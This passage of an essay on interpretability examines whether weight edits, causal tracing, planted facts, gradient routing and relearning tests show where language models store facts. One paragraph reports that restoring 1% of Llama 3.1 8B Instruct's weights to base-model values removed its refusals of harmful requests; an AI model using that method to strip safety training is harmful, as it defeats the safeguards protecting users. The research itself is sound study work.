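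ROME changes answers much more reliably, so Niu and colleagues tested how far its edits extend. After an edit that made GPT-2 XL name Rome as the capital of Canada, the model still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After an edit that made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". They argue from results like these that MLP blocks store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

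The examples are good evidence that a ROME edit attaches a new answer to a particular form of words, but weaker evidence about storage. A printed phone book stores numbers even though it is hard to look up a name by number, and Meng and colleagues had already said that ROME treats the two directions of a fact as separate associations. An edit's failure to spread is also weak evidence of how the original fact was stored, since training may have put it in several places that the edit did not touch. Niu and colleagues are objecting to the word "knowledge", which they hold to a stricter standard than "stored".

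They agree with Hase and colleagues that causal tracing is unreliable, and report that the clear division it finds between MLP blocks and attention disappears for grammar and for many facts. But they reject the suggestion that understanding a mechanism may not help people change it. They think researchers have focused too narrowly on MLP weights, and that an account of the whole circuit would be more useful. They may be right, but their experiments do not test this.

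### Tests on newer models

The pattern that Meng and colleagues found with causal tracing also appears in later models. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) traced facts in Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and two diffusion models of matching size. Diffusion models fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In all four models, restoring the early-to-middle MLP blocks at the last subject token recovered much of the answer. In the diffusion models, edits also worked best at that token. But edits succeeded across a broad range of layers, and the best range overlapped with the traced range but did not match it, so Park and Jo chose layers by testing edits rather than by tracing.

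An edit may fail because it was poorly made, even at a location where a better edit would work, as with the simple edits at Wang and Veitch's random heads. In the diffusion models, their edits worked for one-word answers but did much worse as answers grew longer. The problem was that they had optimised each edit for an entirely masked answer, whereas the model fills in a longer answer piece by piece. Including the partly filled states when they optimised the edit restored much of the performance at the same location.

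Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tested whether each fact has its own best layer to edit. They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B with a variant of ROME, once at the best layer for each fact and once at a single fixed layer for all facts. The differences were generally small. The largest were on WikiBio, a set of biographical texts, where Gemma3-12B's rewrite accuracy was 93.0% with the best layer for each fact, 85.4% with the fixed layer and 68.2% with a layer chosen by causal tracing.

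The fixed layer had an advantage in that comparison because Datta and colleagues chose it by trying edits on the same test facts. They also found that a layer chosen on one set of facts generally does well on others, which they see as a clue to how models organise knowledge. A simpler reading is that edits work well at some layers, whatever the fact. If edit success depended mainly on where training had stored each fact, one layer would suit almost every fact only if training had stored almost all of them there.

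Some evidence favours using causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares edits to Gemma3 at layers chosen by causal tracing with edits at the last three layers. Edits at the traced layers did slightly better on the three standard measures, with a success rate of 95.2% against 94.8%, and clearly better on a further measure of generalisation, at 75.0% against 70.9%. They did worse on a further measure of side effects. However, the last three layers are a weak baseline, because the last layer was the only one where ROME did badly in GPT-J.

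The layer that tracing identifies can also change with the wording of a prompt. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third wording. The weights are the same for all three prompts, so unless the model holds separate copies of the fact for different wordings, at least two of these layers cannot be where it stores the fact. Three prompts are only an illustration, but this variation is expected if tracing follows the route information takes in a particular run.

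An edit can also work better at some depths for reasons unrelated to storage. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) describes an edit to a model's behaviour, measured partly with tests of lying. In three models with 28 to 32 layers, editing only the first 13 to 16 achieved 95% of the full effect. When the edit started from the last layer instead, it had to cover at least 19 layers to achieve as much. The paper's proposed explanation is that an early edit changes what later layers receive, while a late one has to undo a decision the model has already made. The same reasoning would apply to facts. An edit to layers after the heads that copy "Seattle" to the end of the prompt cannot change what those heads copy, wherever the fact came from.

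Researchers still commonly use causal tracing to infer where facts are stored. *Moir* (2026), a knowledge-editing method, uses it to choose which layers to edit and interprets the results as a sign of "highly localized factual storage". *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes the traced layers as "major causal sites for storing facts". *CounterMoral* (2026) skips tracing and applies ROME at the default layer of a software package. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) traces 1,000 facts and also compares eight bands of layers on the same facts. For someone who only wants an edit that works, trying several layers is more direct than tracing.

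### What a successful edit does establish

Tracing and editing are still useful. Tracing drew attention to the last subject token, where the model gathers much of what it will use about the subject. Hase and colleagues defend tracing on these grounds, and point out that ROME works better on average at that token than at others. Editing experiments also helped show that MLP blocks are better targets than late attention blocks, where Meng and colleagues found that edits made the model repeat the new statement without generalising from it. These comparisons between places support claims about where a change is effective.

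If an edit works on paraphrased prompts without changing the answers for neighbouring subjects, the edited component's input must identify the subject well enough to separate the Space Needle from the Colosseum, and later layers must be able to use its output to produce a city. The middle MLP blocks meet both conditions at the last subject token, which helps explain how information moves through the model.

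An edit can justify the claim that the changed weights now hold the new fact. The edited and original models differ only in those weights, and putting the old values back would restore the old answer. This is good evidence of where the researcher put the new answer, "Paris", but no evidence that training had put the original answer, "Seattle", in the same place.

Researchers cannot settle the matter by treating the parameters with the highest attribution scores as the true location. *LACUNA* (2026), a testbed for methods that try to remove information from models, explains that this is circular because it measures only agreement with the attribution method. An edit that changes a model's answer may not delete the underlying fact, which matters if the fact is, for example, a person's address. In the toy network, the edited model outputs "Paris" on every test, but layer B still adds 4 to the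 logit of "Seattle". If later training weakens the edit in layer A from 6 to 3, the model will output "Seattle" again.

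## What evidence would support the word "stored"

Finding where training put a fact requires evidence other than a successful edit, and the evidence needed depends on what "stored" means. Researchers use the word for at least four claims, and a result that supports one may not test the others.

| Claim | Test | Can it hold if the information is spread over many weights? |
|---|---|---|
| The city is decodable from the activations at this site | Train a probe, and test it on landmarks it has not seen | Yes, because it says nothing about which weights supplied the city |
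| These weights supply the city when their input lacks it | Keep the input fixed, put in weights that never learned the fact, and see whether the city disappears from the output | Yes, because several blocks can each supply a part |
| Deleting these weights deletes the fact and little else | Delete them, then measure this fact, other facts and general ability | Yes, if other facts do not depend on the same weights |
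| No other weights can supply the fact | Delete these weights, then try to recover the fact without showing it to the model | Only if the set includes every part and every copy |

The weakest claim is that information can be decoded. Once attention heads have copied "Seattle" to the last position, a probe may be able to decode the city at that position after every later layer, but few people would say all those layers store it.

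The claim that the block supplies the city is closer to the ordinary meaning of "stored", but it is hard to say when an input "lacks" the city, because anyone who knows the Space Needle can name the city from a vector that identifies the landmark. In practice, "lacks" means that a specified probe, trained on other landmarks, cannot recover the city from the vector. Swapping the block's weights avoids this difficulty because the input stays the same. The replacement weights could come from an earlier point in training, as long as the rest of the network has not changed too much since then for the block to work with it.

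A fact can be split across many components or duplicated in several. Suppose the logit for "Paris" is 3. If 100 neurons in different layers each add 0.04 to the logit for "Seattle", the total is 4, and deleting one neuron changes almost nothing. Deleting all 100 removes the fact, so the set could pass every test in the table even though no single neuron would. If instead two blocks each add 4, both supply the fact, but deleting either one still leaves "Seattle" ahead by 4 to 3. The first block therefore "stores" the fact if the word means that the block supplies it, but not if it means that deleting the block removes the fact.

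### Planting facts in known weights

Nobody knows where an ordinary model keeps a fact, so some researchers train new facts into weights they choose. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, and tested them on models trained on older text. For each sentence, they picked a random 0.1% or 1% of the value vectors in the model's MLP blocks and trained only those until the model had memorised the sentence. Then they tested whether five methods could find the corresponding neurons.

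The best method, Hard Concrete, learns which neurons it can switch off while the model still reproduces the sentence. With 0.1% of the vectors planted, it selected 0.5% of the neurons in each layer and found over 80% of the planted ones in three of the four models. Random selection would find about 0.5% of them. Integrated gradients and zeroing one neuron at a time did worse than Hard Concrete but far better than chance. However, Hard Concrete selected five times as many neurons as were planted, so when it found 80% of the planted neurons, they made up only about 16% of its selection.

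*LACUNA* reports much worse results. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of invented people. They split the people into six groups and assigned each group its own random 5% of the weights in most of the network. Text about a person could change only that group's weights, while ordinary text, mixed in throughout, could change any weight. They then applied unlearning methods, which try to remove chosen information from a trained model, to three of the groups, and measured whether the methods changed the weights assigned to those groups more than the others. In the 1-billion-parameter model, with email addresses as the target, none of the methods did much better than chance. SimNPO, which trains the model away from the unwanted answers, scored highest, with an AUC of 0.515, where 0.5 is chance. Yet judging by the model's answers, SimNPO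 removed the addresses almost as well as a comparison method that was given the location of the assigned weights.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Chang and colleagues tested whether methods could identify whole neurons, and planted one sentence at a time in isolation. *LACUNA* measured which individual weights an unlearning method happened to alter, and it did not test Hard Concrete. Its planted weights are also scattered at random, so a method that changes whole matrices will change many of the wrong ones. The low scores show that a model can stop giving an answer even when the changes are poorly targeted at the weights that learned it. They are weaker evidence that no method could find those weights.

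Planting a fact by training only chosen weights on new text gives good evidence that those weights supply the information, because no other weights were updated on that text. The rest of the network is still needed to recognise the name and produce the answer. Since the experimenter chose where the information would go, a method that finds planted facts may do worse on facts learned in ordinary training.

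### Confining knowledge during training

Some researchers use the same control to make knowledge removable from the start. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, choose which part of the network each piece of training text can change. If $a$ is a layer's output and $m$ a mask of ones and zeros, they replace $a$ with

$$\tilde a = m \odot a + (1 - m) \odot \text{stop}(a)$$

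where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry and "stop" keeps a value but blocks the gradient through it. The two terms always add up to $a$, so the model's output is the same as before. Only the backward pass changes, and the text updates the weights behind the unmasked entries.

Their procedure adds spare neurons to a model, routes the unwanted material to them during training and deletes them afterwards. In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 MLP dimensions in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those dimensions raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by 1.687 on a set of biology texts and by 1.939 on ordinary web text, so deletion alone did not meet the requirement to remove "little else". The increase was larger on biology only after they retrained the model for 32 steps on ordinary text and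 then briefly on two of the biology texts. Loss was then 0.182 above its original level on biology and 0.032 above it on web text. The gap was almost as large when they left the 20 routed words out of the calculation, so the deletion had removed more than those words.

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version. Text on the unwanted subject updates only the designated weights, and they switch those weights off for some of the other text so that the model learns to work without them. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 MLP neurons in each block for Spanish.

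They also measured how much Spanish ended up elsewhere. In one run, the model saw 144 million Spanish tokens that nobody had labelled as Spanish, so these could change any weight. After deletion, its Spanish was about as good as that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

or less than 1%. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

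Little leaked because the unlabelled Spanish text mostly updated the Spanish weights anyway. Cloud and colleagues predicted this effect and called it absorption. Once some neurons handle a subject well, they reduce the errors on further text about it, which leaves other neurons little to learn. This suggests that training can concentrate knowledge without a mask on every example, although a mask started the process in these experiments.

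Other researchers have applied the idea to single passages and to behaviour. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) tests ordinary stories that a model sees 128 times and stories with random strings attached. For each, it compares how much the model forgets with how much its general performance drops. A random string has less in common with other text than a story does, so a method that removes the strings with little other damage may not do the same for stories. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports what its researchers believe are the largest experiments so far, with models of 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in supervised fine-tuning. Earlier work used models of at most 5 billion parameters.

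These methods show that weights can store knowledge in the sense that deletion requires. They don't show that ordinary training stores knowledge this way, and the need for special training is some reason to doubt that it does.

### Deleting weights from ordinary models

For models trained in the ordinary way, the closest available test is to delete the weights that a method identifies and check what else the model loses. Chang and colleagues did this with passages that models had memorised, including addresses, poems and Bible verses. They switched off a small fraction of the neurons in nearly every layer and measured the percentage of words the model still reproduced correctly in the target passage and in other memorised passages. The table shows the change in percentage points.

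| Model and method | Neurons switched off | Target passage | Other passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, Hard Concrete | 0.5% | −57.1 | −4.8 |
| GPT-2 XL, integrated gradients | 0.5% | −40.8 | −3.4 |
| Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete | 0.1% | −29.2 | −3.8 |
| Pythia-6.9B, Hard Concrete | 0.5% | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B, integrated gradients | 0.5% | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Pythia-6.9B, random neurons | 0.5% | −0.2 | −0.2 |

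The last column, which shows the damage to other passages, is a better control than the last row, because random neurons are as weak a comparison here as they were for knowledge neurons. It shows how specific the chosen neurons are to the target, and in Pythia-6.9B they were only partly specific. Deleting the neurons for one address often damaged other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues suggest that the method may be imprecise or that the model may use the same neurons for related passages, but deletion alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

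They also tested whether a passage is stored in one layer. In GPT-2 XL, they compared switching off 0.1% of the neurons in each of 47 layers with switching off the same number in a single layer. Spreading the deletions erased much more of the target passage, except when the single layer was layer 1, where deletion badly damaged other passages too. If one layer had held most of the passage, concentrating the deletions there should have erased more. This is reasonable evidence against storage in one layer, at least for long passages and for neurons chosen by integrated gradients.

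Removal is easier when the weights are chosen in advance than when they are chosen afterwards. Chang and colleagues cite Maini and colleagues (2023), who set neurons aside for memorising mislabelled examples and then switched them off. For weights chosen afterwards, Cloud and colleagues cite Guo and colleagues (2024), who retrained only the components that mattered most for a task. They also cite Lo and colleagues (2024), who found that models pruned to remove a concept could relearn it very quickly, and they suggest that the pruning may have missed part of the relevant network. *Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* later compared many removal methods, including those of Chang and Maini, and found that most of the earlier ones were either fast or effective but not both.

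Deleting weights is a crude test of what training put there. If a copy of the model from before the training exists, a researcher can restore the old values instead. Arora and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had been fine-tuned to refuse harmful requests. They used their attribution method to choose 1% of its weights and restored those to their values in the base model. The model stopped refusing and kept its other abilities. This is stronger evidence than a successful edit, because restoring old values could only undo what fine-tuning had done, not add anything new.

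Even so, 1% of this model is about 80 million weights, and the search was designed to find a set that would stop refusals. Other sets might have worked too. To show that these weights are special, researchers would have to run the same search within random parts of the network. Wang and Veitch's results with random heads show why this comparison is needed.

### The relearning test

A researcher can test whether a removed fact is still in the weights by briefly training the model on other facts of the same kind and asking again. Suppose a model has stopped naming Seattle, and brief training on landmarks in Rome and Cairo makes it name Seattle again. The training data did not mention Seattle, so the information must have come from weights that survived the removal.

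*LACUNA* includes a test of this kind. After unlearning, the researchers trained the model to answer questions about a separate set of people, then prompted it 200 times and counted how many of 100 supposedly forgotten people's email addresses it revealed at least once. Many addresses came back after AlphaEdit, a successor to ROME and MEMIT, and after MemFlex, which uses gradients to choose which modules to change. Fewer came back after SimNPO. The fewest came back after the method that was given the location of the right weights, which fits the idea that this method had removed the addresses from where they were.

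Some of those addresses may have been guesses. *LACUNA* classes email addresses as more predictable than driving licence numbers, and a model that has just been trained on other people's addresses may be able to construct a new one from a name. Allowing 200 attempts per person makes a correct guess more likely. For phone and licence numbers, which are harder to guess, SimNPO resisted the test as well as the informed method did. A control would be to ask the model about invented people it has never seen. If it produces their addresses just as often, the test has detected guessing rather than surviving memory.

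Many researchers retrain on the removed material itself. This result is harder to interpret because the model may simply be learning the material again, so the model must be compared with one that never knew the material to see whether it learns faster. Shilov and colleagues made this comparison with a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, from which they had removed biology.

| How they removed biology | Retraining steps to recover it |
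|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method applied after training | 50 |
| Leaving biology articles out of the training data | 325 |
| Leaving out medicine, chemistry and environment articles too | 350 |
| Confining biology to chosen weights and deleting them | 350 |

The model that was trained on the biology articles and then had the weights removed relearned the material no faster than models never trained on it, which is about as close to erasure as a test of this kind can get. RMU scrambles a trained model's internal representations of a subject, and the model's fast recovery afterward suggests that most of the biology was still there. The models are small, though, and Shilov and colleagues measured prediction loss, which may not match what a person could get the model to do.

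The earlier version of the method did less well. Cloud and colleagues retrained small models on 64 of the removed stories. When every such story was correctly labelled, a model that had never seen the stories was the most resistant to this retraining. After they adjusted for the general damage gradient routing had done, it only matched RMU. Its advantage appeared when some of the stories had no label.

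If a fact doesn't return after retraining, longer training, different examples or another prompt might still bring it back. The test can show that other weights are able to supply a fact, but it can't rule this out, so the last claim in the opening table is always provisional.

### Keeping only the highest-scoring matrices

Researchers can delete certain weights to see what a model loses, or keep only those weights to see how much of the behaviour they can produce. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) used the second test to study whether models can describe their own preferences.

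Researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter model to make choices for fictional characters, such as which washing machine Gregor Samsa would buy. Each character had hidden preferences over five attributes, but the training data included only the choices. The researchers then asked the model to state how much weight it gave each attribute. Early in training, its choices correlated well with the intended preferences (0.82), but its statements hardly matched its choices (0.25). Later, these figures rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe itself.

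To compare the two stages, they froze the model at each one and trained a small adapter, a set of extra weight matrices added to the model's own, for a new character. The adapter is a convenient place to look for storage because neither frozen model had been trained on the character, so whatever distinguished that character's preferences had to come from the adapter. They trained 32 pairs of adapters. Both models chose well with all of their adapters, but only the later model also described its choices accurately.

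They scored each matrix in an adapter by attribution patching on one task, say making choices. Then they kept the $k$ highest-scoring matrices, set the rest to zero and ran the other task, describing the choices. The share of the adapter's effect that survived was

$$1 - \frac{D_{KL}(f_\theta \,\|\, f_{\theta,k})}{D_{KL}(f_\theta \,\|\, f_{\theta,0})}$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with the full adapter, $f_{\theta,k}$ is the model with only $k$ adapter matrices active, and $f_{\theta,0}$ is the model with none active. $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of two of these models. If the divergence is 2.0 between $f_\theta$ and $f_{\theta,0}$ and 0.5 between $f_\theta$ and $f_{\theta,k}$, the share is $1 - 0.5/2.0 = 0.75$.

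The accurate adapters needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than the inaccurate ones to recover the same share. In the accurate adapters, the matrices that mattered for choosing were therefore much more useful for describing the choice too. As a control, Atkinson and colleagues kept random matrices instead. These recovered less than the highest-scoring ones, so the scores did help identify the more useful matrices. But random matrices also recovered more in the accurate adapters than in the inaccurate ones. Some of the difference between the groups is therefore unrelated to the scores, and may reflect weights that both tasks share throughout the adapter.

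The test shows that a few matrices are enough to produce much of the effect, but the matrices set to zero could contain a second copy. The two groups are also attached to different frozen models, and the later model may be better at using whatever an adapter adds.

Another experiment suggests why the location of information matters. Atkinson and colleagues trained adapters on a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers. When they trained every layer, the model learned to choose well but could not describe its choices. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its descriptions became markedly more accurate. Their explanation is that the model can only report information that is available early enough for its existing machinery for putting things into words to use. If so, two models can have the same information but differ in what they can do with it because of where it is located.

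### Whether storage is the wrong picture

Some researchers doubt that "stored" is a useful word for what networks do. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) draws on work by Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) on passages that models repeat word for word. Certain words in the opening of a passage trigger the model's lower layers to encode a few influential words of what comes next, and the model fills in the rest with its general language ability. On this account, the passage isn't encoded in any single place. It depends on many triggers and on abilities the model also uses for all other text, so nobody could delete all of it without harming those abilities.

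This is a strong objection to any claim that one layer or a handful of neurons contains a passage, and the results for GPT-2 XL support it. The objection is weaker for a single fact, such as the one about the Space Needle, which may be more compact. *Guess or Recall?* contrasts a whole paragraph with a single fact, and Chang and colleagues also treat the two as different kinds of learning. However, *LACUNA* concedes that memory in ordinary models may not be very localised either.

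A defender of the word can claim that storage is a matter of degree, without claiming that a fact has a single location. The degree depends on how much of the fact the model loses when particular weights are removed, and how much else it loses. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off the top 0.1% of neurons lowered the result for the target passage by 29.2 points and for other passages by 3.8, a ratio of nearly 8 to 1. Going from 0.1% to 0.5% lowered the target by another 28.5 points and the others by another 10.9, a ratio of under 3 to 1. The highest-ranked neurons are fairly specific to the passage, and those further down the list are increasingly shared with other passages.

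That is a real finding about the weights, and it holds whether or not the passage is stored in a specific location. But specificity declines gradually down the list of neurons, with no obvious point where the neurons specific to the passage end and the shared ones begin. A researcher who claims that 0.5% of the neurons store the passage has therefore chosen that cutoff.

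## Choosing words that match the evidence

The sentence "0.5% of the neurons store this passage" doesn't show that the researcher chose the cutoff. "Switching off the top 0.5% of neurons lowered recall of this passage by 58 percentage points and of other memorised passages by 15" reports the same experiment and lets the reader decide whether that amounts to storage. Most interpretability results can be reported this way, by stating what the researcher did, on which prompts, and how much the output changed. Problems usually arise when a writer replaces that description with a single verb, such as "store".

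The table pairs each kind of evidence with a sentence it supports and one it does not. Every row except the last is about the middle-layer MLP block at "Needle" in the Space Needle prompt. The numbers are invented.

| Evidence | A sentence it supports | A sentence it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | "By attribution patching, we estimate that swapping in the block's Eiffel Tower output would lower the logit difference by 1.2." | "Swapping in the block's Eiffel Tower output lowers the logit difference by 1.2." |
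| Probe | "A linear probe names the right city from the block's output for 90% of landmarks it has not seen." | "The model reads the city from this block's output." |
| Noising | "On 200 landmark prompts, replacing the block's output with its output for another landmark lowers the logit difference by 1.4 on average." | "The model cannot name the city without this block." |
| Denoising | "After we change the landmark in the prompt, restoring the block's original output recovers 30% of the logit difference." | "This block looks up the city." |
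| Noising and denoising, with controls | "On new prompts, this block's output affects which city the model names far more than the outputs of comparable blocks do, and swapping it barely affects other tasks." | "This block is the model's mechanism for locating landmarks." |
| Weight edit | "After we edit the block's weights, the model places the Space Needle in Paris in several wordings, and still places the Colosseum in Rome." | "The block's weights stored 'Seattle' before the edit." |
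| Weight removal with a relearning test | "Deleting these weights removes the fact with little damage to other facts, and brief training on other landmarks did not bring it back." | "No other weights hold the fact." |

The two sentences about attribution differ only in whether anyone ran the patch. An estimate made without running it can be far from the measured effect. For the GPT-2 head that detects repeated words, the estimate was less than a quarter of that effect.

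Noising and denoising together support stronger claims than either does alone. *The Epistemic Value of Gain of Function Experiments* makes the same point about genetics, where researchers either disable a gene or add one. Disabling a gene can suggest what it does, but a hidden variable may explain the result. Adding one shows that the gene causes a new property, though perhaps only in the biological context the experiment created. Similarly, a restored activation may work only alongside whatever else is in the corrupted run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, describes evidence for a circuit as strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples.

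### Seven words that need care

A probe can succeed by picking up the wording of a prompt, so "encodes", the usual word for a successful probe, can overstate the result. *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026) reports that a probe could recover the strength of medical evidence from a model's hidden states, but that word statistics alone predicted it better. The paper proposes saying that a model represents something only when the signal survives controls for wording and tests on different data.

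Two properties can also coincide in the test data. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, imagine a neuron that makes a translation model choose the masculine Spanish form for "the doctor". If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the neuron might respond to the profession or to the gender. Only a response to the profession would suggest a biased model, and telling the two apart requires sentences about female doctors or male teachers. "Encodes" is acceptable if a paper defines it as "a linear probe recovers this on new data" and reports such controls. If the writer means that the model uses the information, the claim needs evidence from an intervention.

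In the strict sense of information theory, a vector "contains" the city if someone could work out the city from it. The input embeddings of "Space Needle" already meet this weak standard, because the name determines the city, so saying that layer 15 contains the city does not distinguish it from the input. Layers differ in how easily a particular method can read the city from them. It is therefore more informative to write "A linear probe can read the city at layer 15 but not at layer 2", which names the method and compares the layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recalls that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 built up a rich catalogue of information present in activations, and adds that researchers still need to consider what they may conclude from its presence.

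"Stores" can refer to activations or to weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* uses it for activations when it says that patching locates where a model "stores the match" as it continues a repeated phrase. The match is stored for one run, whereas a stored fact is supposed to be in the weights on every run, so writers should state which they mean. Even for weights, "store" could mean any of the four things distinguished earlier. More specific verbs are available, such as saying that these weights "supply" the city or that deleting them "removes" the fact. A writer who keeps "store" can define it once and report what else the model lost when the weights were deleted.

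"Mediates" suits patching results well if the sentence names both the cause and what it affects, as in "the block mediates the effect of *the landmark* on *the city*." Suppose changing the Space Needle to the Eiffel Tower moves the logit difference from 4 to −4. If copying only the block's Eiffel Tower output into the Space Needle run lowers the difference from 4 to 2, the block mediates a quarter of the change. Zeroing the block would not test this, because it can change the answer even if the block writes the same vector for every landmark.

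Researchers disagree about whether an ablation shows that a part is "necessary". *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens*, an online guide to judging such claims, treats ablation as a test of necessity. Joshi and colleagues count "necessary" as a stronger claim than an ablation can support. A case from memory research suggests stating the conditions along with the result. Several studies argued that the dentate gyrus, part of the brain's hippocampus, was not necessary for retrieving memories, although other work found that it could be sufficient. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* concludes that the region is dispensable only under a defined set of conditions. For a network, those conditions are the prompts, the replacement value and how the other components are allowed to respond. A sentence that includes all three is more informative than the word "necessary": "On 143 of 200 landmark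 prompts, the model stopped giving the right answer when we replaced the block's output with its output for another landmark and let later components respond."

The phrase "is responsible for" invites a fallacy that *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior* describes in animal research. The fallacy is to conclude that a brain circuit controls aggression because manipulating it altered aggressive behaviour. Manipulating a circuit that controls aggression would have that effect, but so could making the animal feel ill. Similarly, ablating a block that every task needs will make a model worse at locating landmarks. The phrase also suggests that the component accounts for most of the effect. Writers can avoid suggesting this by reporting the measured share and a control: "Ablating these heads removes 80% of the effect, against 5% for matched random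 heads."

Naming a component after its function makes a similar claim in fewer words. *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* distinguishes saying that a head belongs to a circuit from calling it a "name mover", which describes its role. An ablation can support the first claim, but the second needs further evidence, for instance that the head's weights fit the supposed function and that the head does not do something else on other inputs. In one of the guide's examples, McDougall and colleagues (2023) described a head's "main role" as copy suppression, which means lowering the scores of words that the model would otherwise repeat. The description fitted 76.9% of a curated set of prompts, and the guide recommends giving that figure and saying that the rest are uncharacterised.

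"The circuit" implies that there is only one. The guide recommends "a circuit", followed by the behaviour and the procedure that found it, unless at least two procedures with different assumptions agree. In its worked example, a method that uses only weights and one that patches activations find circuits with an overlap of 0.61, and the claim is more secure for the components they share. Once a paper has introduced "a circuit", it can refer back to it as "the circuit", so the choice of article matters most in the title and at first mention.

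### How often wording goes beyond the method

Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of this problem. They took 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers published between 2021 and 2026, and ranked each claim's method and wording separately on the causal ladder. For methods, a probe counted as association and activation patching as intervention. For wording, "predicts" counted as association, "causally affects" as intervention, and "computes" or "stores" as the top level. A claim had a gap if its wording ranked above its method.

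Of the 185 scorable claims, 53.5% had a gap between wording and evidence. In 41.1% the wording was one level too high, typically because researchers had patched some activations and written about "the circuit". In 12.4% it was two levels too high, as when a probing study says that a model "encodes" something. Gaps were about as common elsewhere in the papers (52.9%) as in the abstracts (53.3%), so lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain them. Twelve claims had a gap only because of conventional wording, such as a definite article, and excusing them lowers the overall rate to 47.0%.

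The 47–54% range that Joshi and colleagues treat as robust is too narrow, because the labels came from language models that often disagreed. One model, Claude Opus 4.5, produced the main labels with human oversight. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found nothing to correct in 84% of them. Seven models then labelled every claim again from the same instructions. Their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.66 for the level of the method but 0.56 for the level of the claim, below the 0.6 threshold that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. Depending on the model, between 34% and 66% of claims had a gap. Claude Opus 4.5 found a gap in 41.9% when it worked from a fixed prompt. The study is good evidence that strong wording is common, but it can't establish whether most claims are affected.

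Joshi and colleagues describe a pattern in the use of storage language but do not measure how common it is. They discuss a widely cited paper, which they do not name, that used causal tracing and weight editing. The paper says that the model "stores" and "contains" facts, although its experiments showed only that intervening on certain components changed the answer. Elsewhere it says that components "mediate" factual predictions, which fits the evidence. Joshi and colleagues suspect that the stronger word is easy to miss because "stores" feels like a natural description of what an edit reveals. Only three of the 50 papers were mainly about locating knowledge, which is too few to compare with other kinds of paper.

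The word "stores" does go beyond the evidence in that case, but classifying it as a counterfactual claim wrongly suggests that counterfactual evidence would be enough to justify it. A researcher could know exactly what the model would have answered on one prompt with a different activation and still not know which weights supplied the original answer. Storage claims need evidence about weights and how training changed them.

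The study also shows, unintentionally, how unsettled the vocabulary is. Its codebook, the instructions for labelling claims, puts "encodes" at the highest level, but the same authors' checklist for researchers puts "X encodes Y" at the lowest. If a probing study reports that "layer 8 encodes whether the noun is plural", the claim is therefore two levels too strong according to the codebook but correctly worded according to the checklist. Interchange interventions are at the intervention level in the codebook and the counterfactual level in the checklist. "Mediates" is an intervention word in the codebook, but a table elsewhere in the paper treats the claim that a circuit is "a key mediator" as counterfactual. If specialists writing about precise language can't use these words consistently, other researchers won't manage it by choosing verbs more carefully, and will have to define the verb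 or describe the experiment.

### The assumptions behind a causal claim

Even an accurate verb can leave out what a conclusion depends on. Suppose noising a block lowers the logit difference, and the researcher concludes that the model normally uses the block to tell landmarks apart. The conclusion assumes, among other things, that the patch did not activate a dormant pathway. The size of the drop cannot test that assumption, because a dormant pathway could produce the same drop. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) calls such conditions identification assumptions, a term from economics, where researchers are expected to state what their causal conclusions rest on. The paper uses "validation metric substitution" to mean reporting a metric, such as the size of a patching effect, as if it established the assumption.

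An initial audit covered ten papers, chosen to include work on circuits, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing. One person labelled all ten, searching the main texts as well as the abstracts. No paper had a section on its identification assumptions, though six discussed some of them in passing. Five used a validation metric as a substitute for the assumptions, and three more partly did so. The other two kept metrics and assumptions separate, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

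Two people then labelled 30 papers from their titles, abstracts and publication details. Again no paper received credit for a dedicated section. Lin and Liu present this as their firmest result, but nobody can tell from an abstract whether a paper has such a section, so zero out of 30 adds almost nothing to the earlier zero out of ten. An abstract can, however, show whether a paper relies on a metric. Lin and Liu counted metric substitution in 19 of the 30 papers when they settled each disagreement in the paper's favour, and in 26 when they settled each one against it.

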